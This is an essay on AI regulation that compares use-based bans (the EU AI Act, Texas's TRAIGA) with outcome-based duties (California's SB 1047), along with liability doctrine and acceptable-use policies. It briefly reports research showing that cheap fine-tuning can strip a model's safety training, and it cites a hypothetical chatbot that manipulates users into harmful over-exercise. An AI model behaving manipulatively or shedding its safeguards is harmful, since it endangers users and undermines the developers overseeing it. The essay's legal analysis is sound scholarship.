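# Outcome-based and use-based prohibitions for general-purpose AI models

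## The two kinds of prohibition and the problem of unknown uses

Laws can limit what people do with a technology through use-based or outcome-based prohibitions. A use-based prohibition forbids making, supplying or using the technology for a listed application, whether or not harm follows. An outcome-based prohibition forbids causing a specified harm, or creating an unreasonable risk of it, whatever the application. Both kinds are far older than artificial intelligence, and both are easier to apply to a product with one purpose than to a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into many different products. The company that trains such a model does not know what most of its customers will do with it.

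### From the developer to the injured stranger

Suppose a company, the model developer, trains a large language model and sells access to it. A small software firm trains the model further on recorded phone calls and sells the result as a voice agent that calls people on behalf of businesses. The firm is a downstream developer, meaning one that adapts someone else's model or builds a product on it. A debt-collection agency buys the voice agent and becomes the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The agent then calls the employer of a woman who shares a debtor's name, and she loses her job. She is the injured stranger. She never bought or used the system or agreed to any terms, so she has no contract to rely on.

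Real chains are longer. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, also count cloud companies, data suppliers, hosting sites and app stores. They note that one company can hold several positions at once. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and also runs a store for products based on them. Many organisations work downstream. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service to access and adapt OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by late 2023.

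Under the European Union's AI Act, a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. A man who uses a chatbot at home to write threatening letters therefore has none of a deployer's duties, though ordinary criminal law still applies to him. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows the Act's rule in sorting thousands of recorded AI incidents by the organisations behind them. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that those harmed by AI systems are often third parties, groups or society at large, not the users. The UK government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation uses the term "impacted third party" for such people.

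The model developer may not have known about the debt collector. With an older kind of system, the developer usually would have known. A firm that builds a credit-scoring tool knows the task, trains on data chosen for that task and often works alongside the customer. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why this is different for general-purpose models. Developers train a general-purpose language model largely by having it predict missing words in enormous amounts of text, not by training it for a particular application. Another firm can then fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset) without knowing how the original developer built it, and the original developer may never hear about it.

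Testing before release only partly solves this problem. The tests mostly measure general abilities such as reasoning, and Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance on particular real tasks "often quite tenuous". Changes made after release weaken that link further. Some of the experiments that Williams and colleagues collect cheaply removed a model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact, and one found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken safeguards by accident. The software firm in the example might have weakened the safeguards this way without either company noticing. Modification can also make a model more capable. In another study, most of the techniques improved benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

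The developer still has some knowledge of how its model might be misused. It knows its training data, its test results and the kinds of misuse its staff tried out, and it can watch for abuse if customers reach the model through its servers. It loses most of this ability to monitor use with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing blame in AI systems, argues that a drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its own clinical data predicted it, and that courts should treat an AI developer's records the same way. So an "unknown" use may be one the developer has never heard of, or one whose harms it had no warning of. The developer may never have heard of the debt-collection agency and still have a document on file warning that voice agents will harass the wrong people.

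### What each kind of rule forbids

Criminal law has long contained both kinds of prohibition. A ban on possessing a listed drug is the familiar model for a use-based prohibition. E-Law Resources' *Actus reus in criminal law* classes possession of drugs as a conduct crime, along with perjury, where the lie completes the offence whether or not anybody believes it. Someone with heroin locked in a drawer has broken the law even if nobody ever takes it. Because the ban covers only listed drugs, a chemist who invents a new intoxicant commits no offence under it until the legislature adds the compound or writes a catch-all clause.

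Causing death by careless driving is an outcome-based prohibition. A driver who glances at a phone and hits nobody has not committed it, although a lesser offence may apply. Saylor Academy's *The Elements of a Crime* explains that when a crime requires a bad result, the prosecution must also prove harm and causation. How the driver caused the death matters much less, and the same rule covers vans, sports cars and tractors.

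AI law contains both kinds of prohibition. Article 5 of the AI Act is use-based. It forbids a list of practices, including scraping facial images to build recognition databases, and a company that supplies a tool for this is in breach even without proof that the database hurt anyone. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was outcome-based. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes its central duty, under which developers of the largest models would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", defined as certain outcomes involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The duty would have applied whether the harm came through a chatbot, a laboratory tool or a trading system.

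When a statute's wording is ambiguous, deleting part of it can show which kind of rule it is. The rule is use-based if the text still describes a wrong without the harm, and outcome-based if it still describes a wrong without the application. Rules that fall under the second half of the definition, "or creating an unreasonable risk of it", are still outcome-based under this test. Dangerous driving, for example, is an offence even when no one is hurt, but nobody can explain what makes the driving dangerous without naming the injury it might cause.

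### Rules that resemble prohibitions on uses or outcomes

SB 1047 also combined its duty of care with two things that people often confuse with a prohibition, the first of which was a size trigger. The bill covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (a count of arithmetic steps), and a later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Such a trigger determines who the law covers but not what it forbids them to do. A legislature could attach it to a ban on listed uses, a duty to avoid harm or a filing requirement. A size trigger can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released around the time of the veto, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. They would prefer a trigger based on the company, such as $1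 billion in yearly spending on advanced AI research, but that too would only determine which firms some further rule applies to.

The bill would also have required safety plans describing how developers would test for critical harms and reduce the risk of them. This is a process duty, so a company can breach it by failing to write the plan even if its model never hurts anyone, and can follow every step and still cause a disaster. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, build their account of AI regulation on this difference. Their "guardrails" are fixed limits, which include both bans on particular uses and requirements to avoid specific outcomes, so both kinds of prohibition discussed here are guardrails. Their "leashes" are duties to run a continuing system of risk management, under which the firm must plan, act, check and correct. They class Article 5 of the AI Act as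 a guardrail and the Act's risk-management requirements for high-risk systems as leashes.

The phrase "outcome-based regulation" causes more confusion than either. Writers on regulation often use it for a rule that sets a goal and lets firms choose how to reach it. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 American study of safety rules, illustrates the confusion. It sorts rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributing cause or the whole problem. A limit on a factory's sulphur dioxide emissions commands an end concerning one cause, while an order to avoid transport accidents commands an end concerning the whole problem. The framework puts "outcome-based regulation" in the second of these groups, along with liability for accidents and general duties. One such duty is the American requirement that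 employers keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure. The similar term "performance-based" appears in two groups of the same scheme.

Unlike an outcome-based prohibition, an emissions limit applies to what a factory emits, whether or not anyone is harmed. The factory breaches the limit by exceeding it even if nobody breathes the gas, and complies by staying under it even if a neighbour falls ill, though she may still be able to sue. The workplace duty is much closer to an outcome-based prohibition in the sense used here, since it concerns the injury itself.

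Some policy documents use "outcomes" even more loosely. In its white paper, the UK government promised to regulate "by focusing on the context and outcomes of AI", and the Center for Data Innovation's *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (2023) repeated that description. "Outcomes" there meant the effects that regulators should consider when deciding how strict to be. The government proposed no new prohibitions at the start. Existing regulators would apply general principles in their own sectors, at first at their own discretion.

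### Fines, damages and fault

A breach can lead to a fine, damages, or both. A fine punishes the company and goes to the public purse, and the regulator may not need to find a victim. Damages go to the injured person, who must prove that she suffered harm and that the defendant is responsible. One phone call from the voice agent could lead to both. Use-based prohibitions usually come with fines and outcome-based ones often with damages, but legislatures can mix them. SB 1047, for example, would have let California's attorney general seek damages for critical harms.

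Some harms have no obvious claimant. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had given investors. The warnings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to things like the information environment or democratic processes. The researchers argue that this is because no single person can hold a company to account for a harm that falls on everyone. These warnings are only indirect evidence about liability, but the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, damages claims will do almost nothing about such harms.

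Where a claim exists, the standard of fault matters. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. American lawyers often state it using Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a party is liable if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of that harm, *L*. *Unsettled Law* (2024) applies this formula to AI.

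*B* < *P* × *L*

As a hypothetical example, if there is a 1% chance each year that a mistaken call from the debt-collection agency costs someone $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, and the agency is negligent if it refuses to spend $500 on checking identities. To do the same calculation, the model developer would need to estimate the probability and size of harms across every product that anyone might build. It would also need a precaution that stops the bad calls without stopping the appointment reminders. *Unsettled Law* concedes that nobody knows precisely what reasonable measures are for a technology with so many purposes.

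Recklessness is a further degree of fault in criminal law. A negligent person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while Achieving the Dream's *Elements of Crimes* defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards" it. A developer that read its own warning and released the model anyway is therefore in a different position from one that never thought about voice agents.

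Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, and a defendant who took every sensible precaution may still have to pay. But the victim must connect the harm to the defendant, and most strict rules have other conditions, such as a defect in the product.

Foreseeability is the most important limit on liability when the use was unknown. Courts generally do not hold people responsible for harm they could not reasonably have expected, which Wang and colleagues call "a bedrock limitation" on liability in most instances. They connect it with a general reluctance to hold the makers of general-purpose tools liable when those tools have substantial lawful uses. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people arrange by phone. They add that upstream companies should not escape responsibility altogether, because these companies keep control over the systems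 they release.

A developer may be liable even if it could foresee a harm only in general terms. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) cites a 1949 Mississippi case, United Novelty Co. v. Daniels, in which a worker was cleaning coin-operated machines with petrol in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran from one of the machines to the heater, caught fire and ran back, and the explosion killed him. The company was liable because the general risk of fire was foreseeable, even though the rat's part in it was not. If courts treat a model in this way, a developer that could foresee harassment by automated phone calls cannot defend itself by saying that it had never heard of this agency or this woman. The comparison is weak in one respect, because the company in Mississippi controlled the room, the petrol and the heater, whereas two other businesses made their own decisions between the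 model developer's work and the phone call.

Those intervening decisions bear on causation, which is a separate question from foresight. The claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the link is close enough for the law to recognise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information on how they manage risk. Fine-tuning makes this harder because it blends the two firms' work. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can cleanly separate the finished system into its original parts to see what each firm contributed to the result. This may be one reason Williams and colleagues found so few verifiable cases of a downstream modification causing concrete harm.

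Unknown uses cause problems at different times under the two kinds of prohibition. A legislature writing a use-based rule must anticipate the use, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers, most of them generalists, can do this for models whose abilities keep widening. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expresses similar doubt about even very sophisticated lists of risks. If debt collection by voice agent is not on the list, the ban applies to no one in the chain. Under an outcome-based rule, no one has to predict the use, but a court must later decide whether the model developer should have, and how to divide the loss among the three companies. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) identified that division as an open question, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the fit of existing liability law as uncertain.

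## Prohibiting listed uses

Eight use-based prohibitions in Article 5 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) have applied since 2 February 2025. Each is a single long sentence that names some acts, then an application of AI, and in several cases an exception. Two more bans, on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images and on child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

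### The parts of a ban

A ban on a listed use specifies who must follow it, the banned application, the mental element (the state of mind, if any, that the law requires), the exceptions and the penalty.

Seven of the eight bans apply to anyone who places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The first two acts mostly concern the provider, which supplies the system under its own name, and the third concerns the deployer. The ban on live facial recognition by police covers only use, so a company does not breach it by selling such a system to a police force.

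All eight bans apply to AI systems, and none mentions general-purpose models, which the Act treats as something that companies build into systems. A public chatbot is a system, and the company that supplies it is the provider. But if a company sells only the underlying model, like the one behind the debt collector's voice agent, Article 5 does not clearly hold it responsible for what its customers build. The Act puts separate duties on such companies, with lower maximum fines of 3% of turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

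The listed applications come with very different conditions attached:

| Listed application | Further conditions in the text | Exceptions in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour; significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None |
| Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour; significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None |
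| Social scoring | The score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | None |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |
| Building facial recognition databases | Untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV | None |
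| Inferring emotions | In a workplace or education institution | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | None | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data; some police work |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Use only | Strictly necessary searches for certain victims, serious threats and suspects, with prior authorisation |

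The table has no column for state of mind because most of the bans apply regardless of it. An employer that uses software to read its workers' moods from their faces breaks the law whether it wanted to spy on them or improve their morale. Intent can still affect the size of the fine, since Article 99 of the Act lists whether the breach was intentional or negligent among the factors that authorities weigh.

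Some exceptions appear outside Article 5. The Act does not apply to research before release or to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it imposes no duties on people for their private use of AI. A company that sells the same system to an intelligence agency and to the police loses the national security exclusion. Open-source systems are also normally exempt, unless they fall under Article 5.

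The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. National authorities enforce the bans, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the arrangement as highly fragmented and decentralised. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to an authority. The law firm Paul, Weiss says affected people may be able to ask national courts for injunctions, but the Act gives them no express right to damages. A worker whose employer illegally monitored her face might get the monitoring stopped, but she would have to seek compensation under another law.

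### Two bans that also require harm

The ban on inferring emotions at work is purely use-based. Its text contains no reference to harm, so an employer breaches it as soon as it uses software to infer workers' emotions, even if the software is accurate and nobody reads the results.

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability, by contrast, are hybrids of a use-based and an outcome-based prohibition, because they depend on both conduct and harm. Without the words "significant harm", the ban on manipulation would forbid some systems that are now lawful. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the example of a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques openly and respects its users' choices. If the ban didn't refer to techniques, it would become a general duty not to influence people into harming themselves, and might cover whisky advertisements.

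The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that an authority must find a listed technique, a material distortion of someone's behaviour and significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely, with a plausible causal link connecting all three. Bruises and passing discomfort normally do not count as significant harm. Serious injury does, and psychological or financial damage can, especially if it lasts or affects children.

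"Objective or effect" means that a supplier's intent to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. A system can learn manipulative behaviour from its training data, or from human feedback that rewards it, without anyone intending it. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that its provider designed to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot pushes users to exercise excessively without rest or water, and it is reasonable to expect that some will obey and suffer a heart attack, the ban can apply despite the provider's good intentions.

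But the Commission adds a condition that the article does not spell out. It considers whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent it. A provider that tested the chatbot and built in protections is in a much better position than one that did not. A provider is also not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in his own life that it could not have known about. This interpretation brings the ban close to a safeguards test, under which a provider breaks the law only if it lacks adequate measures against a foreseeable harmful result.

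An advantage of this hybrid form is that the legislature did not need to predict how people would use a general-purpose system. The same ban covers a chatbot used as a tutor, a companion or a shop assistant. However, a provider cannot tell from the text alone how much harm is "significant" or how likely is "reasonably likely".

The ban on social scoring falls somewhere between the hybrids and the pure bans. The score has to lead to worse treatment of somebody, but that person need not suffer significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a welfare agency that uses data such as ethnic origin or skin colour to estimate the probability of fraud by people claiming household allowances.

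Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the list as a whole. The Commission's guidelines state that the bans should be interpreted narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. Paul, Weiss tells clients that the Commission generally reads them broadly. The general statement favours a narrow reading, but the Commission interprets particular words such as "workplace" and "emotion" broadly, and it interprets the medical and safety exception narrowly, which also widens the ban.

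### Who breaks the ban on inferring emotions?

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation and process images from a phone's camera. During the demonstration a researcher asked it to guess his emotional state from the camera image, and it did. The same day, Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI by company, quoted the European ban in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* and asked whether ChatGPT was now unlawful in European schools and workplaces. He argued that people may lawfully read one another's faces, so there is no obvious reason why ChatGPT should not be allowed to.

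Ball used the example to distinguish rules about the use of a technology from rules about conduct. He prefers conduct-based regulation, under which murder, theft and fraud are illegal whatever tool the offender uses, and lawmakers update existing statutes where AI makes new crimes possible. This is close to an outcome-based prohibition but not identical, since attempted fraud is a crime even if nobody loses money.

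Ball first wrote, correctly, that the ability is illegal "depending on the location and context". He later wrote, without that qualification, that it is illegal under the European Union's regime. A few cases show that this claim is too broad.

A man who asks ChatGPT whether his sister looks upset does not violate the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, because he is at home and is not a deployer. A call centre that uses the same function to track anger in its employees' voices does violate it. The call centre may still track its customers' anger, perhaps to help staff cope with difficult calls. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, highlights this distinction between workers and customers. A student may choose a language-learning app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it. The Commission counts job applicants as being in the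 workplace.

The employer or school is usually the party that breaks the rule, and the capability itself is lawful. The boundary is still hard to apply to a general-purpose system, because one prompt can cross it. According to the Commission, software infers an emotion if it concludes that an employee is happy, but not if it only records that she is smiling. A manager who asks a chatbot to describe a video call may get either kind of description without intending to monitor anyone's feelings.

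The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voices and typing rhythm. An employer that pastes its workers' emails into a chatbot and asks which workers are resentful therefore seems to fall outside the ban, although the chatbot may do this fairly well. The article itself does not mention biometric data. The Commission took the limit from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system" for consistency, and a court could disagree.

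The Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles) justify the ban partly on the grounds that such systems are unreliable, since expressions of emotion vary between cultures and even within one person. They also refer to the imbalance of power between employers and workers. Neither reason answers Ball's comparison with human judgement very well, because both also apply to a manager who misreads his staff's expressions. Scale is arguably a better reason, since software can watch every face all day and a manager cannot.

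His objection to listing uses is stronger. The legislature had to decide in advance that reading a worker's mood is unacceptable but reading a customer's mood is tolerable, while the technology was still changing. Even a list narrow enough to avoid banning ChatGPT can draw lines that later look arbitrary.

### What the Commission expects of suppliers

OpenAI's own legal position remains unclear, because the article also forbids placing on the market a system "to infer emotions" in workplaces. ChatGPT is on the market and can infer emotions, and one footnote in the guidelines suggests that this capability is enough to meet that condition at the point of sale. But if the capability alone were enough for the whole offence, no company could sell a general-purpose system that can process images of faces.

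Three paragraphs of the guidelines point to a more moderate answer. Under paragraph 14, which deals with deployers, "use" covers any misuse that amounts to a banned practice, whether or not the supplier could have foreseen it. An employer that uses an AI system to infer its workers' emotions is therefore responsible even if the supplier's contract forbade that use.

In paragraph 40, the Commission says that suppliers should not release systems, including general-purpose ones, that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way. It expects them to build in effective safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. It also expects terms of use that exclude the banned practices, and instructions that explain them and the human oversight required. Deployers should not bypass the safeguards.

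Paragraph 41 applies this to emotion recognition, where the supplier of a general-purpose system may not know where a customer will use the function or whether the medical or safety exception applies. A technical block would also stop the man in Lyon, so the supplier may have to rely mainly on its terms and instructions. It must also act if it learns, for example through a complaint or checks on its own platform, that a particular customer is misusing the system.

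"Reasonably likely" is hard to apply to a product with a huge customer base. If a million European businesses use a chatbot and one in ten thousand tries to monitor its workers' emotions, that is a hundred breaches. The supplier can be almost certain that some will happen without knowing of any particular one. The Commission cannot mean that this makes the chatbot illegal, since its own example assumes the opposite. In practice, the answer depends on whether the supplier took proportionate measures, which the guidelines leave to be decided case by case.

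Enforcing a rule about uses also requires someone to see those uses. Ball's post quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that regulating use leads naturally to universal surveillance. The Commission tries to avoid this by stating that suppliers' checks should not become general monitoring of their customers. But the duty to act on known misuse then depends on how much the supplier sees. A company that checks its own platform will find more breaches that it has to deal with than a company that publishes a system for download or does not check, which gives suppliers some reason not to check.

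The Commission approved the guidelines containing these expectations as a draft in February 2025. Its cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), explained that they would apply only after formal adoption. The Commission formally adopted them in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are still not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A supplier that follows paragraph 40 therefore has a good argument that it complies with the Act, but could still be found in breach.

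### Texas and the test of intent

Texas also lists prohibited uses, but bases the list on what the developer or deployer intended. Governor Greg Abbott signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA, House Bill 149) in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, Texas is the fourth American state with an AI law that applies across sectors.

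The text, now in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), resembles Article 5 in places. It has bans on manipulation, social scoring and some uses of biometric data, although the last two apply only to government bodies. Nothing in it specifically forbids private employers to infer their workers' emotions. The main difference is in the mental element:

- Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.
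- Nobody may do so "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group. Evidence that a system treats one group worse is not enough by itself to show that intent.
- Nobody may do so with the "sole intent" of infringing someone's constitutional rights.
- Nobody may develop or distribute a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

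A developer that does not know of a use almost automatically falls outside bans like these. To intend a result, a person must have it in mind, either as a goal or, on the widest legal definitions, as something practically certain to follow. If a landlord connects a general-purpose model to his rental applications and instructs it to reject tenants of a certain religion, he intends to discriminate, but a model developer that has never heard of him cannot have intended that result.

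Showing that the developer had a general warning also does little to prove intent to discriminate. If a company released a model after its staff predicted in an internal memo that some landlords would use it to discriminate, the release might be reckless, and might well be negligent. But the company would not have intended the discrimination, because it would have been just as happy, and probably happier, if no landlord had done it.

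"Sole intent" narrows the bans further. They cover an app that exists only to make sexual deepfakes of real people, but almost certainly not a general image generator that makes them on request, since its developer had many other aims. A deepfake company could try to escape the bans by adding a few harmless editing tools, although a court might not accept this.

The statute provides that a defendant may not be found liable for "another person" using its system in a prohibited way. This almost completely solves the problem of unknown uses, because a model developer's liability depends only on its own intentions.

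If the maker of the well-being chatbot never meant to hurt anyone but the chatbot urges users towards serious self-harm, the European ban on manipulation can apply because of the effect, while the Texan ban does not because no one intended that result. The Texan rule is far easier for a company to understand and comply with. But it leaves out the cases that general-purpose models make most likely, which are harmful uses the developer did not foresee and harmful behaviours no one foresaw.

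Enforcement is gentler as well. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the bans, and must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. If the company does not, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one. A continuing violation can bring a penalty of up to $40,000 a day, or $14.6 million over a year. The statute also protects companies that discover a violation through their own testing, which gives them a better incentive to look for problems than the European guidelines do. Defendants are also presumed to have used reasonable care, which is odd in a law whose bans mostly depend on intent.

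### Private lists of forbidden uses

AI companies also put their own lists of forbidden uses, called acceptable-use policies, in their contracts with customers. These policies have the same parts as a statutory ban, except that they apply to whoever accepted the terms and the usual penalty is losing the account.

A developer's usage policy can be more detailed than a statute and quicker to change. If a developer discovers that debt collectors are harassing strangers with voice agents, it can forbid this within a week and cut off the software firm responsible, without proving anything in court. Unlike a legislature, it can also see some of what its customers do, if they reach the model through its servers.

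A contractual prohibition is weak because it binds only those who agreed to it, and only as long as the supplier chooses to enforce it. The woman who lost her job over the mistaken phone call generally cannot sue to enforce it. The developer's terms may bind the software firm, but they bind the debt-collection agency only if the firm puts the same terms into its own contracts. The developer can also rewrite the list or overlook a breach by a valuable customer.

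Companies' own lists of prohibited uses also affect how the legal prohibitions apply. In Europe, they are among the minimum measures the Commission expects, but a company that relied on its terms alone when better safeguards were feasible would fall short of paragraph 40. In Texas, a policy that forbids discrimination would be close to a complete defence, because it would make it very hard to prove that the company intended to discriminate.

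Developers' private lists of prohibited uses are much harder to enforce for open-weight models, because a developer cannot cut off somebody who has already downloaded the model. Some of these models have licences that forbid certain uses. The licence that the BigScience research project attached to its BLOOM model in 2022, for example, ruled out giving medical advice and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same restrictions. To enforce such a licence, the developer would have to find the person, prove the breach and go to court, possibly in another country. Other models have ordinary open-source licences without use restrictions. A statutory ban is more useful here because it applies to the deployer whatever the licence terms, even if it is no easier to enforce.

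Private lists of forbidden uses matter especially for military use, since laws like the AI Act leave it out. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned such limits on a government customer. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that Anthropic had sought assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ability also lets a supplier enforce a list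 of forbidden uses. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and in mid-November the ruling against it still stood.

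## Prohibiting harmful results

A legislature that forbids a harmful result instead of listing prohibited uses has to decide which harms count, how bad they must be and how closely the developer's work must be connected to them. Criminal law has dealt with these questions for far longer than AI law has.

### Offences of conduct and offences of result

Possessing heroin is an offence of conduct, while causing death by careless driving is an offence of result, which also requires that the conduct cause harm. The difference matters most when another person's actions come between the conduct and the harm.

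In 2007 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held that a man named Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter after he filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. Kennedy had broken the drug laws by handing over the syringe, but the Lords reasoned that an informed adult who freely injects himself causes his own death. Some American states have passed statutes that hold the supplier responsible for the death even if the user injected himself. A legislature can therefore choose whether a supplier is liable for harm that follows from someone else's decision. A model developer is in roughly Kennedy's position, except that Kennedy knew whom he was supplying.

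Offences that require a harmful result also depend on luck. Two drivers may be equally careless, but only one might hit and kill a cyclist. Legislatures therefore add endangerment offences, such as reckless endangerment in New York, which requires a serious risk but no injury. In 1993 the English Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of London's Science Museum over cooling towers containing the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease, without proof that any passer-by had breathed them in.

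Outcome-based AI rules fall into the same two types. Liability after the fact makes a developer pay once its model has contributed to a harm. A release ban prohibits releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of that harm, and an authority can enforce it before anyone is hurt. Both types of AI rule are mostly civil law, with penalties, injunctions and damages instead of prison.

### California's SB 1047

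SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, was the fullest attempt to combine the two. The legislature had passed it by 29 August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

It would have applied only to models above the size trigger described earlier. From 2027 a state agency would have set the number of training operations, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so the agency could not have extended the law to cheaper models, however capable they became.

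The bill also covered modified models. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all the duties. Below that threshold, the altered copy was a "derivative", and the original developer had to guard against its risks too. The software firm that trained a voice agent on recorded phone calls would have been far below the threshold. But the clause on fine-tuned derivatives was poorly drafted. Read literally, it covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million, which would leave out nearly all of the cheap modifications that Williams and colleagues describe. A court might have treated this as a drafting error, or found that the original model had helped to cause the harm anyway.

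"Critical harm" covered four situations:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties.
- A model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, and the attacks cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.
- A model acting with limited human oversight causes harm on the same scale, through behaviour that would be a serious crime if a human did it.
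- Some other grave harm to public safety occurs that is comparably severe.

The definitions set no number for "mass casualties". They excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, and harm from a combination of software to which the model made no material contribution. The harm to the woman who lost her job over the debt collector's phone call would have fallen far below the threshold. Like almost everyone whom AI harms on a small scale, she would have had to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

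Before release, a developer had to assess whether its model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. A separate subsection prohibited the developer from making the model available to the public, or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because this subsection did not mention care, a developer that tested conscientiously but reached the wrong conclusion might have breached it, although courts usually judge whether a risk is unreasonable by what a careful person would have known.

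To judge a developer's care, a court would have looked at the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how all this compared with what developers of similarly powerful models did. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison would have helped a company that matched its peers, even if they were all doing too little.

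The state's attorney general could sue, and so could employees who faced retaliation for whistleblowing. The bill gave injured people and their families no new right to sue, but it left their rights under other laws intact. The attorney general could claim a penalty only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, regardless of the number of deaths. If the compute cost $100 million, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. Damages, including punitive damages, could have been much higher. An injunction did not require harm, so a court could have blocked a release in advance. The bill also voided contract terms that passed this liability to customers, so the developer could not have used its terms of service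 to shift it to the software firm.

### The governor's objection

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system is used in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is use-based, since he wanted the law's strictness to depend on the application. He said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI in the previous 30 days.

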